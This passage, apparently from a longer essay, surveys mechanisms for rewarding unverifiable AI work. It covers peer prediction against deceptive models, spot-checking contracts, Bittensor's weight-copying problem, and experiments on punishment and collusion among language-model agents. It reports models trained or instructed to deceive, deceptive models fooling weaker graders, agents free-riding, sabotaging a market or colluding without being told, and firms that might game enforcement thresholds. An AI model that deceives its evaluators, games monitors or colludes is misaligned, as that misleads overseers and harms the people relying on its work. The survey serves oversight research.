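The main training experiment used 37,079 questions in 85 subjects, including mathematics, medicine, law and philosophy. Every question had a known answer, but Qiu and colleagues hid the answers from the scoring method and used them only to measure accuracy. They also turned the multiple-choice questions into open ones, so the models had to write out their reasoning.

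The researchers first made Llama-3.1-8B less truthful by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. To repair it, they had four copies of the original model answer the questions, one of which was told to deceive. The only expert was SmolLM-135M, about one-sixtieth the size of the damaged model. They then paired high-scoring answers with low-scoring ones and trained the damaged model on 120,000 such pairs to make it more likely to give the high-scoring answers.

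This recovered most of the lost accuracy. Training on an ordinary grader's scores recovered less, whether the grader was the same 135-million-parameter model or a 7-billion-parameter one. So a model too weak to judge the answers could still produce a useful training signal by comparing them.

The experiment's setup favoured the method in two ways. Three of the four copies that wrote the training answers were honest, so most of the answers were honest. The training answers were also fixed, so the model could not try new tricks and keep the ones that scored well. Qiu and colleagues consider the method robust to optimisation pressure, but peer prediction has not been tested under the conditions that produced the exploits in rubric training, where a grader scored the model's latest answers over hundreds of steps. The same kind of training barely changed an ordinary Llama model, so the method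 seems better at removing deliberate deception than at improving a model that is already honest.

### Weak experts and strong liars

Qiu and colleagues also measured how well the scores separated honest answers from deceptive ones. The honest and deceptive participants were the same model with different instructions, so the scores could not separate them by differences in ability. The participants had 2, 8 or 27 billion parameters, and the experts had from 135 million to 7 billion parameters.

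Ordinary graders did worse than chance when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size, presumably because the false answers were written to convince. Peer prediction improved as the size gap widened, and still worked when the participants were more than 100 times the size of the expert.

A strong expert can often work out the target's answer by itself, which leaves the source little to earn. If the expert already gives that answer a probability of 95%, even a perfect source can earn only ln(1/0.95) ≈ 0.05. An expert that starts at 50% has to rely on the source, which can earn up to 0.69 by helping and lose far more by misleading the expert.

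The method might merely reward answers that resemble the majority's. Qiu and colleagues tested this with three honest and three deceptive models from different companies, and weaker experts still did better. The same was true of a model that had not been told to deceive but had learned to mislead people during ordinary training on human feedback. Scores on single questions are noisy. When one honest and one deceptive copy of a model competed, the honest copy scored higher on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on the models involved.

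Detecting deliberate lies is also easier than detecting honest mistakes. Another test measured the correlation between an answer's score and whether the answer was correct:

| Size of expert or grader (parameters) | Peer prediction | Ordinary grader |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 500 million | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
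| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Peer prediction was better with small models, but the largest grader did best overall. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, peer prediction tended to score wrong answers higher than right ones. A principal that has a capable grader it trusts should therefore probably use it. Peer prediction is more useful when the models doing the work are much stronger than any model the principal trusts.

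All these correlations are low partly because they compare a continuous score with a right-or-wrong grade. When averaged over whole subjects, score and accuracy had a correlation of 0.82 in biology and 0.80 in mathematics, but only 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues suspect that models disagree less about the odds in scientific subjects, so those subjects come closer to meeting the assumption of a shared prior. If so, the method will be weakest on much of the work where it is most needed, such as advice and marketing.

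They recommend choosing an expert by trying several on a small set of tasks with known answers. This is sensible because the results depend heavily on the expert, but a principal with only unverifiable tasks would have to take the test set from other work, where a different expert might be best. Computing time is a smaller obstacle. Scoring all 37,000 questions with two 8-billion-parameter participants took 20 to 80 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 10 to 30 hours for an ordinary grader and one participant.

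### Hiring a second worker for some of the tasks

Peer prediction needs several agents to do every task. Bohren and Kravitz (2013), in *Incentives for Spot Market Labor When Output is Unverifiable*, designed a contract that duplicates only some of the work. Their example is an auction website that hires people online to check images for obscenity. Looking at an image takes 2 cents' worth of a worker's time. Since 95% of the images are acceptable, a worker who approves everything without looking will usually be right.

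The site gives each worker a batch of images and secretly assigns some of them to a second worker as well. It pays for the whole batch only if the two agree on every duplicated image. Each worker therefore monitors the other, and the site needs no supervisors. The wage per image has to be at least

w = c / (1 − [(1 − q + 2qπ)/(1 + q)]ᴶ),

where c is the cost of looking, q the chance that the site duplicates an image, π the share of acceptable images and J the number of images in a batch. The expression in square brackets is a shirker's chance of getting through one image without a mismatch.

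If each worker checks only one image, the site has to duplicate every image and pay both workers 40 cents, or 80 cents per image. With batches of ten, the site duplicates about 80% of the images, and the cost per image falls to just under 10 cents. With batches of 100, it would duplicate 28% and pay about 3 cents per image. Larger batches cost less because a shirker who approves everything might match a careful worker on one image, but is unlikely to do so on dozens. The all-or-nothing bonus for a pair of summaries saves money for the same reason.

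Bohren and Kravitz argue that duplicated tasks are better than tasks with known answers, such as the planted errors in AI suggestions, because duplicates are also useful work. Suppose two workers each check ten images for a site, and two of each worker's images are tests. If the site already has the answers to the test images, it gets answers for 16 new images. If it tests both workers on the same two new images, it gets answers for 18.

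That comparison assumes that the workers are looking. If nobody looks, everyone still collects full pay, which is better for them than doing the work. *Managing Information Production in Teams* (Ichihashi, Li and Zou, 2024) finds the same problem when each worker's pay depends on matching both neighbours in a line. The problem threatens any scheme that pays for agreement, including Bittensor, a blockchain market whose evaluators earn more when they agree with one another.

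Ichihashi and colleagues rule out the outcome in which everyone shirks by starting from something the principal already knows. They consider workers who investigate related questions, such as whether advertising is profitable in several similar cities. The principal knows the answer for one city and pays the first worker for matching it, so that worker has a reason to work whatever the others do. The second worker earns a bonus for matching the first, the third for matching the second, and so on. Because the second worker knows the first will work, the second has a reason to work too, and the same reasoning applies to each later worker. The drawback is that the principal assigns workers to cities closer to the one it knows, and so learns less about distant ones.

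Secret duplication reduces that loss. The principal usually spreads the workers out, but occasionally assigns one to check another. The workers don't know when this is happening, so they all work all the time. These results suggest that planted errors are worth using even if duplicates produce more useful work, since a few known answers can rule out an agreement among the workers to do nothing.

The contract suits yes-or-no questions better than research summaries. In Bohren and Kravitz's basic model, a worker who looks always sees the truth, so a mismatch proves that somebody shirked. But two careful summaries of forty papers will differ in many places. When diligent workers can make mistakes, Bohren and Kravitz recommend checking less often, to avoid withholding pay from good workers too often. Peer prediction handles disagreement better because it measures how informative one answer is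 about another and doesn't require them to match.

### Honest reports and hidden actions

All of these schemes reward what an agent reports. Tian (2026), in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, a theoretical paper from October 2026, studies agents that first report something they know and then act on a task. Tian proves that a large enough peer score can make false reports unprofitable when there are only a few possible reports and each implies a different prediction about what other agents will report. The multiplier on the score has to be at least

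w = (gain from the lie) / (distance between the two predictions),

where the distance is the sum of the squared differences between the predictions. Suppose an honest report implies an 80% chance that another agent reports yes, and a false one implies 20%. The distance is 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72, so preventing a lie worth 36 cents takes a multiplier of at least 50 cents.

Small exaggerations are harder to prevent. An agent that overstates its confidence by a small amount h may gain in proportion to h, while the penalty is proportional to h². If the gain is h and the penalty is w × h², the agent benefits from any exaggeration smaller than 1/w. Raising w lowers this threshold but never to zero. One small exaggeration may not matter, but many agents exaggerating in the same direction could mislead the principal.

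The larger limitation is that a peer score for reports gives the agent no new reason to act well after reporting. Tian treats this later conduct as a separate requirement, which the principal has to meet with other rewards or with consequences for the agent's future.

This is consistent with Miller and colleagues, whose payments encourage effort because their reviewers make the effort before they report. Similarly, reading forty papers before writing a summary can make it more informative about other careful summaries, so a peer score can reward the reading as long as the other agents read the papers too. By contrast, a peer score might lead an agent to recommend the marketing plan it believes in, but the agent would earn the same score if it then ran the campaign badly.

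## Bittensor, a market that pays evaluators for agreeing

Bittensor is a blockchain network that pays for AI work in its own token, TAO. Unlike peer prediction, which rewards information, Bittensor rewards its evaluators for agreeing. A lot of money depends on the result. *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (Maymin, 2026) put the network's TAO issuance at about $1.2 million a day.

The network consists of separate markets called subnets, each for one kind of task, such as generating text or images. Miners do the work and validators score it. Anyone who owns TAO can stake it with a validator, which gives that validator's scores more influence and earns the owner a share of the validator's income. Miners and validators each get 41% of a subnet's rewards, and the subnet's creator gets 18%.

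Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus* explains why ordinary checks don't work here. A storage network can demand cryptographic proof that a file is still there, but generated text comes with no such proof. Different validators also test miners on different prompts, so a dishonest score can look like an honest disagreement.

### How scores become payments

About every 72 minutes, the network runs the same calculation in each subnet:

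1. Each validator submits scores for the miners. Its scores add up to 1, so a higher score for one miner means less for the others.
2. For each miner, the network finds the highest score that validators with at least half the stake support, meaning that they gave that score or more. This benchmark is the stake-weighted median.
3. The network cuts (or "clips") any score above the benchmark down to it.
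4. Each miner earns in proportion to its clipped scores, weighted by stake.
5. Each validator earns according to its stake and how much of its scoring survived the clipping.

Suppose a subnet pays for research summaries and has two miners, A and B. The validator with 60% of the stake gives A a score of 0.2. The other two, with 25% and 15%, give it 0.9 and 0.8. Only 25% of the stake supports a score of 0.9, and only 40% supports 0.8, so the benchmark drops to 0.2. The network cuts both higher scores to 0.2, which becomes A's final score. A plain stake-weighted average would have given it 0.465.

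The largest holder decides the benchmark because it has more than half the stake, no matter how many small validators disagree. If the three validators had held 45%, 35% and 20% of the stake instead, the benchmark would have been 0.8.

Validators earn through bonds, which are claims on the miners' success. A validator's bond with a miner is its share of that miner's clipped, stake-weighted score, averaged over time, with each new round typically counting for 10%. Its pay is the sum of its bonds, each multiplied by the miner's share of the rewards. With steady scores and the default settings, this simplifies to

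validator's share = SᵢTᵢ / Σ SₖTₖ,

where Sᵢ is the validator's stake, Tᵢ is the total of its scores after clipping, and the sum covers all the validators.

| Stake | Scores for A and B | Total after clipping | Share of validators' pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.2 and 0.8 | 1.0 | 82% |
| 25% | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.3 | 10% |
| 15% | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.4 | 8% |

The calculation is the same whether or not the largest holder is right. The holder may have noticed that A invents citations, or it may own B.

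Bittensor defends against the second possibility by assuming that most of the stake is honest. In its simulations, an honest group with 60% of the stake faces a coalition that gives its own miners whatever scores it likes. If validators on the same side all score alike, the honest group keeps its share of the stake as long as it produces 60% of the useful work. With the levels of disagreement that Bittensor usually observes, the group must produce 67% to 73%. If the requirement is 73%, a coalition with 40% of the stake and 30% of the useful work can gradually gain a majority. The protection is weakest for work on which honest judges differ, which includes most unverifiable tasks. The simulations also assume that honest validators, taken together, judge the work correctly, so they don't cover lazy validators.

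A validator that notices a good new miner before the others can also earn nothing for the discovery. By default, the network ignores all of the validator's score above the benchmark, which stays at zero while validators holding most of the stake still score the miner at zero. Bittensor acknowledges that the full penalty may be too harsh on validators that explore, and subnets can reduce it.

### Copying other validators' scores

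In the example, the validator with 25% of the stake would have earned 27% of the validators' pay, instead of 10%, by submitting the largest holder's scores. It also would not have needed to read any summaries.

This temptation has been a serious problem because scores on the blockchain were public. A copier could wait for them to appear, then calculate the stake-weighted median and submit it. *Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024), a working paper from Opentensor, the foundation then developing the network, proves under simplifying assumptions that matching the consensus maximises a validator's pay for the round. An honest validator sometimes disagrees with the others and loses part of its score, so a good copier can earn more than any honest validator. Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem* says many large copiers did this.

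Some validators had little choice but to copy. According to Taostats' *Weight Copying*, miners on some subnets ignore requests from validators with little stake. A new validator needs good returns to attract stake, and it can earn them by copying even while miners ignore its requests.

The remedy is called commit-reveal. Validators submit encrypted scores, and the network reveals them only after a delay, so a copier has only old scores to copy. Subnet owners can set the delay. Taostats' *Commit Reveal 3.0* dates the third version to December 2024.

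Opentensor had tested the idea on historical data from 30 subnets, adding a hypothetical copier with 5% of the stake to each. With delays of up to about a day, the copier's return fell below the median validator's in 20 of the 30 subnets, but copying remained worthwhile in all of them. Validators keep 18% of their backers' earnings by default, so a copier would earn more by closing down and backing another validator only if its return fell to 82% of the median, which did not happen in any subnet. Longer delays also slow the recognition of new miners, which may lose their places before they have built up a score.

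Hiding scores prevents copying only if the right scores keep changing. If the same three suppliers write the best research summaries every week, an evaluator can copy last week's scores and still match today's. Bittensor concedes that nothing can prevent copying in that case and advises subnet owners to design tasks that demand continuous improvement. This advice suits a contest to build the fastest software better than a service whose customers want steady quality.

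Nor does hiding scores stop validators from all taking the same shortcut, such as favouring long summaries.

Opentensor recommended commit-reveal only for work whose true quality eventually becomes known, such as weather forecasts. Where it never does, as with summarising text, Opentensor recommended peer prediction. It also suggested occasional tests with known answers, much like planted errors, but left them for future work. In August 2026, Bittensor still described a rule that pays all validators for staying close to consensus.

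*TrustedStake Pledges to Fight Weight Copying*, an article on the trade blog TAO Daily, quotes a staking company's claim that copiers and honest validators now earn almost the same. Even if that is right, copying is still more profitable, because copiers don't pay for evaluation.

### What stake bought before 2025

In *Bittensor Protocol*, the largest study of the network, Lui and Sun (2025) collected 6.66 million daily records from 64 subnets, covering March 2023 to 12 February 2025. They measured how closely stake, performance and reward moved together within each subnet.

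| Correlation | Miners | Validators |
|---|---|---|
| Stake with reward | 0.50 to 0.80 | 0.80 to 0.95 |
| Performance with reward | 0.10 to 0.30 | about 0.50 |
| Stake with performance | about 0 | 0.45 to 0.65 |

Lui and Sun conclude that the network rewards wealth much more than quality. The link between validators' rewards and their stake is expected because stake is part of the reward formula. The figures for miners look worse for Bittensor but are hard to interpret.

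Their measure of a miner's performance is what Bittensor calls trust, the fraction of the miner's stake-weighted score that remains after clipping. Miner A's trust in the example is 0.2/0.465, or 43%. If every validator gives a miner 0.01, that miner has a trust of 100% but earns almost nothing. Trust therefore measures how much validators agree about a miner, so even a network that rewarded quality perfectly could show a weak correlation between trust and pay.

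The link between miners' stake and their pay has a similar problem. Lui and Sun think stake drives earnings, but the payment formula doesn't include a miner's own stake. Earnings may instead drive stake, since miners that earn a lot and leave their tokens staked will build up a large stake. Maymin notes that miners often reinvest their rewards in the same subnet.

The figures on concentration are stronger evidence. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake, and in over half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets could have formed a majority. These figures include miners, whose stake carries no vote. Among validators alone, the top 1% held a median of 66%, which is still a lot of power in a system that relies on an honest majority. One owner may also have several wallets, so the true concentration could be higher.

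Lui and Sun work for FLock.io, another decentralised AI company, so they have a commercial interest in the comparison. But their employer's system has a similar weakness. *Scaling Decentralized Learning with FLock* (2025) says that validators earn more when their scores are closer to a stake-weighted consensus and when they have more stake.

They propose ignoring any stake above the 88th percentile, which in their data raises the share of wallets needed for a majority from 1–2% to about 20%. A large holder could get around this cap by splitting its tokens among several wallets. They also propose basing miners' pay partly or wholly on trust. That raises the correlation between trust and pay almost by definition, but this pay rule could reward a miner whose work every validator considers mediocre.

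### After the redesign

On 13 February 2025, the day after Lui and Sun's data end, Bittensor changed how it divides new TAO among subnets. Until then, the 64 largest validators had decided the shares by vote. Now each subnet has its own token, and investors back a subnet by exchanging TAO for that token. At first, a subnet's share depended on the price of its token. Since November 2025, it has depended on how much more TAO investors put into the subnet than they take out.

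The redesign kept the clipped median within each subnet but changed what counts as stake. A validator's weight is now its holding of the subnet's token plus 0.18 times its TAO. Only the 64 largest validators in a subnet can submit scores. An optional newer version of the rule, which each subnet can choose to adopt, lets each bond adjust at its own speed. The *Yuma Consensus 3 (YC3) Migration Guide* says this version also removes a penalty on validators for being small.

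Stakers had no vote on any of this. Blockworks' *Bittensor Token Transparency Filing* reports that a single foundation runs the computers that produce the blocks, and that any two of three key-holders can change the software. One of the founders aims to decentralise control fully by around December 2027.

Nobody appears to have repeated Lui and Sun's correlations since the redesign, and the newer figures measure different things. FlowSniper's *The Subnet Hierarchy* compared 25 large validators over the 90 days to June 2026 and found that, on 91% of subnets, the best return for stakers came from one of the same four. FlowSniper, a trading product that backs one of the four by default, takes this as evidence of quality, but a validator can also earn high returns by predicting the consensus well or charging low fees. On concentration, TAO Daily's *Taoswap Introduces New Subnet Indices to Measure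 Decentralization in Bittensor* describes a subnet where it would take 64 holders to form a majority, but presents that subnet as a standout example.

The market that replaced the vote is also an imperfect judge of subnets. Each subnet's token trades against a pool of TAO, and Maymin, who co-owns a Bittensor project, shows that staking newly issued TAO into the pool raises the token's price by roughly

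Δp/p ≈ 2Δτ/τ,

where τ is the TAO already in the pool and Δτ is the amount added. Adding 10 TAO to a pool of 1,000 raises the price by about 2%, while adding it to a pool of 100,000 raises it by 0.02%. A small subnet's token can therefore rise quickly without any improvement in its work. From February 2025 to March 2026, tokens in the smallest third of subnets outperformed those in the largest third by an average of 1.01 percentage points a day. The gap fell from 1.17 to 0.51 after the network halved its issue of TAO in December 2025, close to the halving that the formula predicts.

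Rewarding inflows created a different problem. Miners are paid in the subnet's token and often sell it, and those sales count against the subnet when the network divides up new TAO. An owner can avoid this by destroying the miners' pay before they receive it. Gaspar's *State of Bittensor* reports that on 16 April 2026, 67 of the 128 subnets were destroying at least 99% of miners' pay, and only 20 were destroying none. Gaspar owns a company that benefits from interest in Bittensor, which makes this unflattering figure more credible.

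The count predates a May 2026 upgrade that, according to the validator company xTAO (2026), doubled the number of subnet places to 256 and gave the best-performing subnets a larger share of TAO. Some of those 67 subnets may pay their miners in other ways. In those that don't, a miner gains almost nothing by ranking first, however carefully the validators score its work.

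## Letting agents punish free-riders at their own expense

Careful scoring benefits everyone who holds a Bittensor subnet's token, but only the validator that reads the summaries pays for reading them. Economists study this kind of problem with the public goods game. In a common version, each of four players receives 20 tokens per round and decides how many to put in a shared pot. Each player then receives 0.4 tokens for every token in the pot, even if they put in nothing.

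A player therefore loses 0.6 tokens for each token contributed, while the group receives 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 tokens. If all four players contribute everything, each ends the round with 32 tokens, compared with 20 if nobody contributes. A player who keeps everything while the other three contribute everything gets 20 + 0.4 × 60 = 44 tokens, and the others get 24 each. Whatever the others do, a player earns 12 more tokens by keeping all 20 than by contributing them.

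Four AI agents that pool their notes on the forty papers about four-day weeks would be in much the same position. Each paper that one agent reads properly improves all four summaries, but only that agent uses computation to read it. The consultancy can't see who skimmed, but the other agents may notice because they have to work from the notes. This is a reason to let them impose the penalties.

Peer punishment takes place in a second stage of each round of the game. The players see what everyone contributed, and each can pay 1 token to take 3 away from another player. A player who keeps 20 tokens instead of contributing them gains 12, so five such penalties, which take away 15, make free-riding unprofitable.

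### Who pays for the punishment

Those penalties cost 5 tokens. Suppose one player pays for all of them, and the free-rider contributes fully in the next round. Each of the other three players gains 0.4 × 20 = 8 tokens from that contribution. After paying for the penalties, the punisher is 3 tokens ahead, while the other two are 8 ahead. Each of the three would therefore rather let another player punish, and if they all wait, the free-rider goes unpunished. Economists call this the second-order free-rider problem. It is worse in the last round, because no later cooperation can repay the punisher.

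People will punish free-riders even at their own expense. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) cites human experiments by Fehr and Gächter and by Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, in which the option to punish raised final-round contributions from about 3 tokens to about 15. But Herrmann and colleagues found that in some societies people often punish generous contributors too, which is called antisocial punishment, and this cancels the benefit.

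### Language models that could choose their rules

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models would pay to enforce cooperation. Seven agents running the same model played for 15 rounds. Each round, every agent first chose between a group whose members could reward and punish one another and one without those options. The agents then contributed tokens to their own group's pot, which was multiplied by 1.6 and split equally among the group's members. With all seven in one group, a contributed token returned only 0.23 to its giver, so the incentive to free-ride was stronger than in the four-player game.

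Each agent also had a separate 20 tokens, which members of the sanctioning group could spend to reward or punish one another. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient 1 token, and each token spent on a punishment took away 3. Agents could see what everyone had done in recent rounds, but the numbers identifying them changed each round, so no agent could single out another for what it had done in earlier rounds.

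The table compares the models with people who played a similar game in an experiment by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach. A free-rider here is an agent that contributed 5 tokens or fewer.

| Player | Average contribution (of 20) | Free-riders | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | Near 0% by the end | 93% by the end | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 100% | 0.06 |
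| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 59% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 98% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 98% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% | 70% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 100% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 43% | 0.22 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 48% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 28% | 0.60 |

The models in the last five rows are reasoning models, which OpenAI trained to work through a problem at length before answering. They all contributed less than any of the ordinary models. In one explanation, o1-mini wrote that it should contribute nothing because the group it had joined had no way to enforce cooperation.

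It is less clear that reasoning itself caused the gap. When o3-mini reasoned for longer, it contributed more, although the high-effort figure comes from a single run. All the reasoning models came from one company, whose training methods could explain part of the gap. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones may behave differently.

Every model also rewarded more often than it punished, while people did the opposite. A reward only moves a token from one agent to another, but a punishment destroys four, the one spent and the three removed. GPT-4o almost never punished and earned the most, 48.1 tokens per round, even though Llama contributed far more. High-effort o3-mini earned 37.0, less than the 40 it would have had if nobody had contributed or punished. Its contributions alone would have brought the average to 47.5, so punishment must have destroyed more than 10 tokens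 per agent per round.

I'm tempted to read Llama's near-perfect record as a success for sanctions, but

 the study's own variations count against it. Llama contributed 18.8 tokens when a punishment removed only 1 token instead of 3, and 18.5 when a punishment cost 3 tokens to impose. If fear of punishment had sustained its contributions, weakening the punishment should have reduced them. The explanations that the cooperative models gave for their contributions point the same way. About 92% appealed to the benefits of cooperation, and 14% mentioned avoiding retaliation. A model's stated reasons may not be what drove its choice, but here they fit its behaviour.

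Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues never tested the agents without a sanctioning group, so Llama might have contributed just as much with no sanctions available.

### The same game with and without punishment

Teo did make that comparison, using the four-player game with a return of 0.4. The agents were Qwen 2.5 models in six sizes, and they played ten rounds. At every size, the option to punish slightly lowered contributions in the final round.

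| Model size (parameters) | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 9.8 | 9.5 |
| 1.5 billion | 13.0 | 10.8 |
| 3 billion | 11.5 | 9.1 |
| 7 billion | 15.6 | 13.6 |
| 14 billion | 12.5 | 10.3 |
| 32 billion | 8.0 | 7.5 |

One reason punishment didn't raise contributions is that several models punished high contributors more than low ones. In the models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, an agent received roughly half a point more punishment for each extra token it contributed. People who punish generous players are often free-riders taking revenge, but the models showed almost no sign of retaliation. The largest model did punish low contributors more, yet its contributions still didn't rise. Teo treats the targeting results as tentative because they changed with the wording of the prompt. The software also recorded any answer it couldn't read as a decision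 not to punish, so the models may have punished more than the data show.

These results conflict with those of Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues less than they seem to. One study found that some models cooperate when sanctions are available, and the other found that adding punishment doesn't make models cooperate more. Both findings would be true if training mostly determines how much language models cooperate.

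But the design of Teo's experiment made punishment less likely to work. The contribution prompts printed in the paper contain no warning that punishment may follow, so an agent could at most have inferred it from lower earnings in earlier rounds. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues explained the sanctions before each decision, listed the penalties the agent had received, and asked for its reasoning, whereas Teo's agents replied with only a number. Teo's agents were also smaller models, and they could not reward anyone or move to another group.

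Punishment also had less of a decline to prevent among the Qwen models than among people. Without punishment, people's contributions fell to about 3 tokens by the last round, while the Qwen models still contributed between 8 and 16. A fairer test would clearly warn a capable model about the penalties and compare its contributions with and without them.

### A market with cheats in it

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) compared voluntary punishment with seven other arrangements in a simulated market. Each of the 18 agents, all running DeepSeek-V3, produced one of three goods and needed the other two. An agent lost 1 point for each unit it produced and gained 3 for each unit it consumed of a good it needed. Agents bartered with their neighbours, and either side could cheat by taking the goods and delivering nothing. Every agent was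 instructed to maximise its own total and told it had no obligation to cooperate.

The market ran for 200 rounds. Ng and Shen added programmed cheats, which never delivered, after rounds 50, 100 and 150. After the last addition, these cheats made up 16 of the 34 traders. Each score below is the sum of the original agents' average points per round.

| Arrangement | First 50 rounds (no programmed cheats) | All 200 rounds |
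|---|---|---|
| A neutral program carries out the exchange | 359 | 1,556 |
| Agents choose their trading partners | 339 | 1,352 |
| Automatic warnings, fines and suspensions | 318 | 1,288 |
| Messages only | 318 | 1,209 |
| Contracts with a penalty for breach | 271 | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 283 | 1,105 |
| Complaints to an adjudicator, for a fee | 206 | 852 |
| Voluntary punishment | 189 | 685 |

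Under voluntary punishment, an agent could anonymously spend 1 point to take 3 from another. This produced the worst result, 43% below the market with only messages. Ng and Shen blame the second-order problem, arguing that the agents left the punishing to others, but that can't be the full explanation, because a market where nobody punished should have done about as well as the one with only messages. This market was already far behind in the first 50 rounds, before any programmed cheats arrived. Either the agents punished one another and destroyed points, or the threat of anonymous penalties made them trade less. A count of punishments would help decide between these explanations, but the paper doesn't give one.

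A program that watched every trade imposed the automatic penalties. It acted against agents that cheated in more than 40% of their recent trades, cheated the same partner repeatedly, or produced or traded very little. An offender first received a warning, then fines of 2, 4 and 6 points, and finally a three-round suspension. This market did 7% better than the one with only messages, a small margin given that each arrangement was run only once. The two scored the same in the first 50 rounds, when every agent could respond to incentives.

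The later rounds provide little evidence about deterrence, because the programmed cheats would have cheated whatever the penalty. Suspending them could keep them out of the market for a while, but fining them could not change what they did. The original agents could also deal with cheats without paying to punish them, since they remembered how each partner had behaved and could refuse to trade with it again.

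In the most successful arrangement, both sides could hand a trade to the neutral program, which made cheating impossible by exchanging the goods simultaneously. Ng and Shen then replaced the simple cheats with language models they had told to sabotage the market. The strongest attack combined tempting offers with messages that cited real trades and added unverifiable claims about a partner's motives. It lowered the original agents' score by 13%, but they kept earning points.

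That remedy suits exchanges where the only thing to check is whether the goods arrived. A neutral program could hold the consultancy's payment until the research summary arrived, but it couldn't check whether the agent had read the papers.

### Penalties that need no volunteer

The automatic penalties in that market were adapted from a system designed to stop collusion.

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) built that system for a simulated market in which two firms, each run by a language model, decide how much of each of two products to make. Earlier work had shown that language models in this position often divide the market without being told to collude, with each firm specialising in one product and avoiding competition with the other.

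Their remedy is a governance graph, a public list of the states a firm can be in and the events that move it from one to another. A firm starts as active. If a program detects signs of collusion, the firm receives a warning, then a fine, and as a last resort a suspension that forces its production to zero. Fines rise from 35% of the round's profit to 75% and then 100%, with a minimum of $200. A firm that improves its behaviour for two consecutive rounds earns a credit that reduces its penalty.

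As in Becker's model, the chance of a penalty times its size has to match the gain from the offence, which here is the extra profit from colluding. No other firm has to pay for the enforcement, so the second-order problem doesn't arise, although somebody still has to build and run the program.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran 90 markets under each of three sets of rules, using GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, alone and in pairs. They graded collusion from 0 (none) to 4 (severe).

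| Rules | Average grade | Markets with severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 3.1 | 50% |
| A written ban in the prompt | 3.0 | 44% |
| The governance graph | 1.8 | 6% |

The written ban had no consistent effect. It reduced collusion between two Grok firms from 3.2 to 2.4 but increased it between two GPT-5 Mini firms from 2.9 to 3.6. The governance graph reduced collusion in all six combinations of models. It worked through enforcement as well as the threat of it, since the program imposed 427 fines, nearly five per market, and took some action in 81 of the 90 markets.

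This is the best evidence here that penalties can change how language models behave, but part of the improvement may come from more specific instructions rather than fines. Every round, firms under the governance graph also received a notice of their current status with advice on how to recover, while firms under the written ban saw the same fixed text. No group in the main comparison received the notices without the fines, so that comparison can't separate their effects.

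The program also checked for much the same patterns that the experiment used to grade collusion, which were firms that specialise and products that one firm dominates. A firm could avoid both patterns and still keep prices high by producing less of everything. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms might learn to game fixed thresholds. Total profits fell by 16%, but that figure includes the fines, so it doesn't show how much customers gained.

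A simple program could enforce these rules because market shares are public numbers. To penalise an agent for careless notes on a paper, the program would need a grader to decide which notes were careless, and the agent could learn to exploit the grader's mistakes.

### Training agents to punish

The language models in these experiments had fixed weights, so penalties could influence them only through the text they read. In older work, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues trained agents from scratch in a world where the agents could punish one another. Their 2022 paper, *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, studies how groups learn to follow rules, including pointless ones.

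The idea that pointless rules might be useful came from *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2018), which calls a rule silly if following it brings no direct material benefit to anyone else. In the paper's model, group members enforce the rules voluntarily, and groups with more silly rules do better as long as those rules place no burden on members. Silly rules give members more chances to see whether the group enforces its rules, and so whether it is likely to enforce the important ones.

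Köster and colleagues found that practice is another benefit. In a 2021 manuscript of their paper, *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, eight agents at a time move around a grid and earn 4 points for each berry they eat. One colour of berry is poisonous. A hundred steps after eating one, an agent starts to earn only 1 point per berry. The delay makes it very hard for the agent to work out which berry caused the drop.

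An agent can also fire a beam, which loses it 20 points and its target 35. In some runs, eating the poisonous berry was taboo, and any agent that ate one was marked by a change of colour that the others could see. Hitting a marked agent earned the punisher 35 points, a net gain of 15. This removes the second-order problem by rewarding the punisher, much as an auditor is rewarded for a catch. Each such hit still loses the group 20 points overall, so punishment is worthwhile only if it eventually improves behaviour.

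Agents without a taboo never learned to avoid the poison. Agents with the taboo first stopped hitting unmarked agents, then became better at hitting marked ones, and finally began to avoid the poisonous berry. Adding a second taboo, on a harmless berry, sped up this learning. It led to more violations early in training, which gave the agents more practice at punishing, and they later spent less time poisoned than agents with only the first taboo. But the group's total reward was higher only in the middle of training, and Köster and colleagues suggest that the burden of enforcing a useless rule may be one reason.

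Köster and colleagues programmed the taboos into the environment. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues later built an agent that learns norms from the sanctions it sees others receive. *The emergence of division of labor through decentralized social sanctioning* (2022) applied sanctions between agents to the problem of how a group comes to divide up its work.

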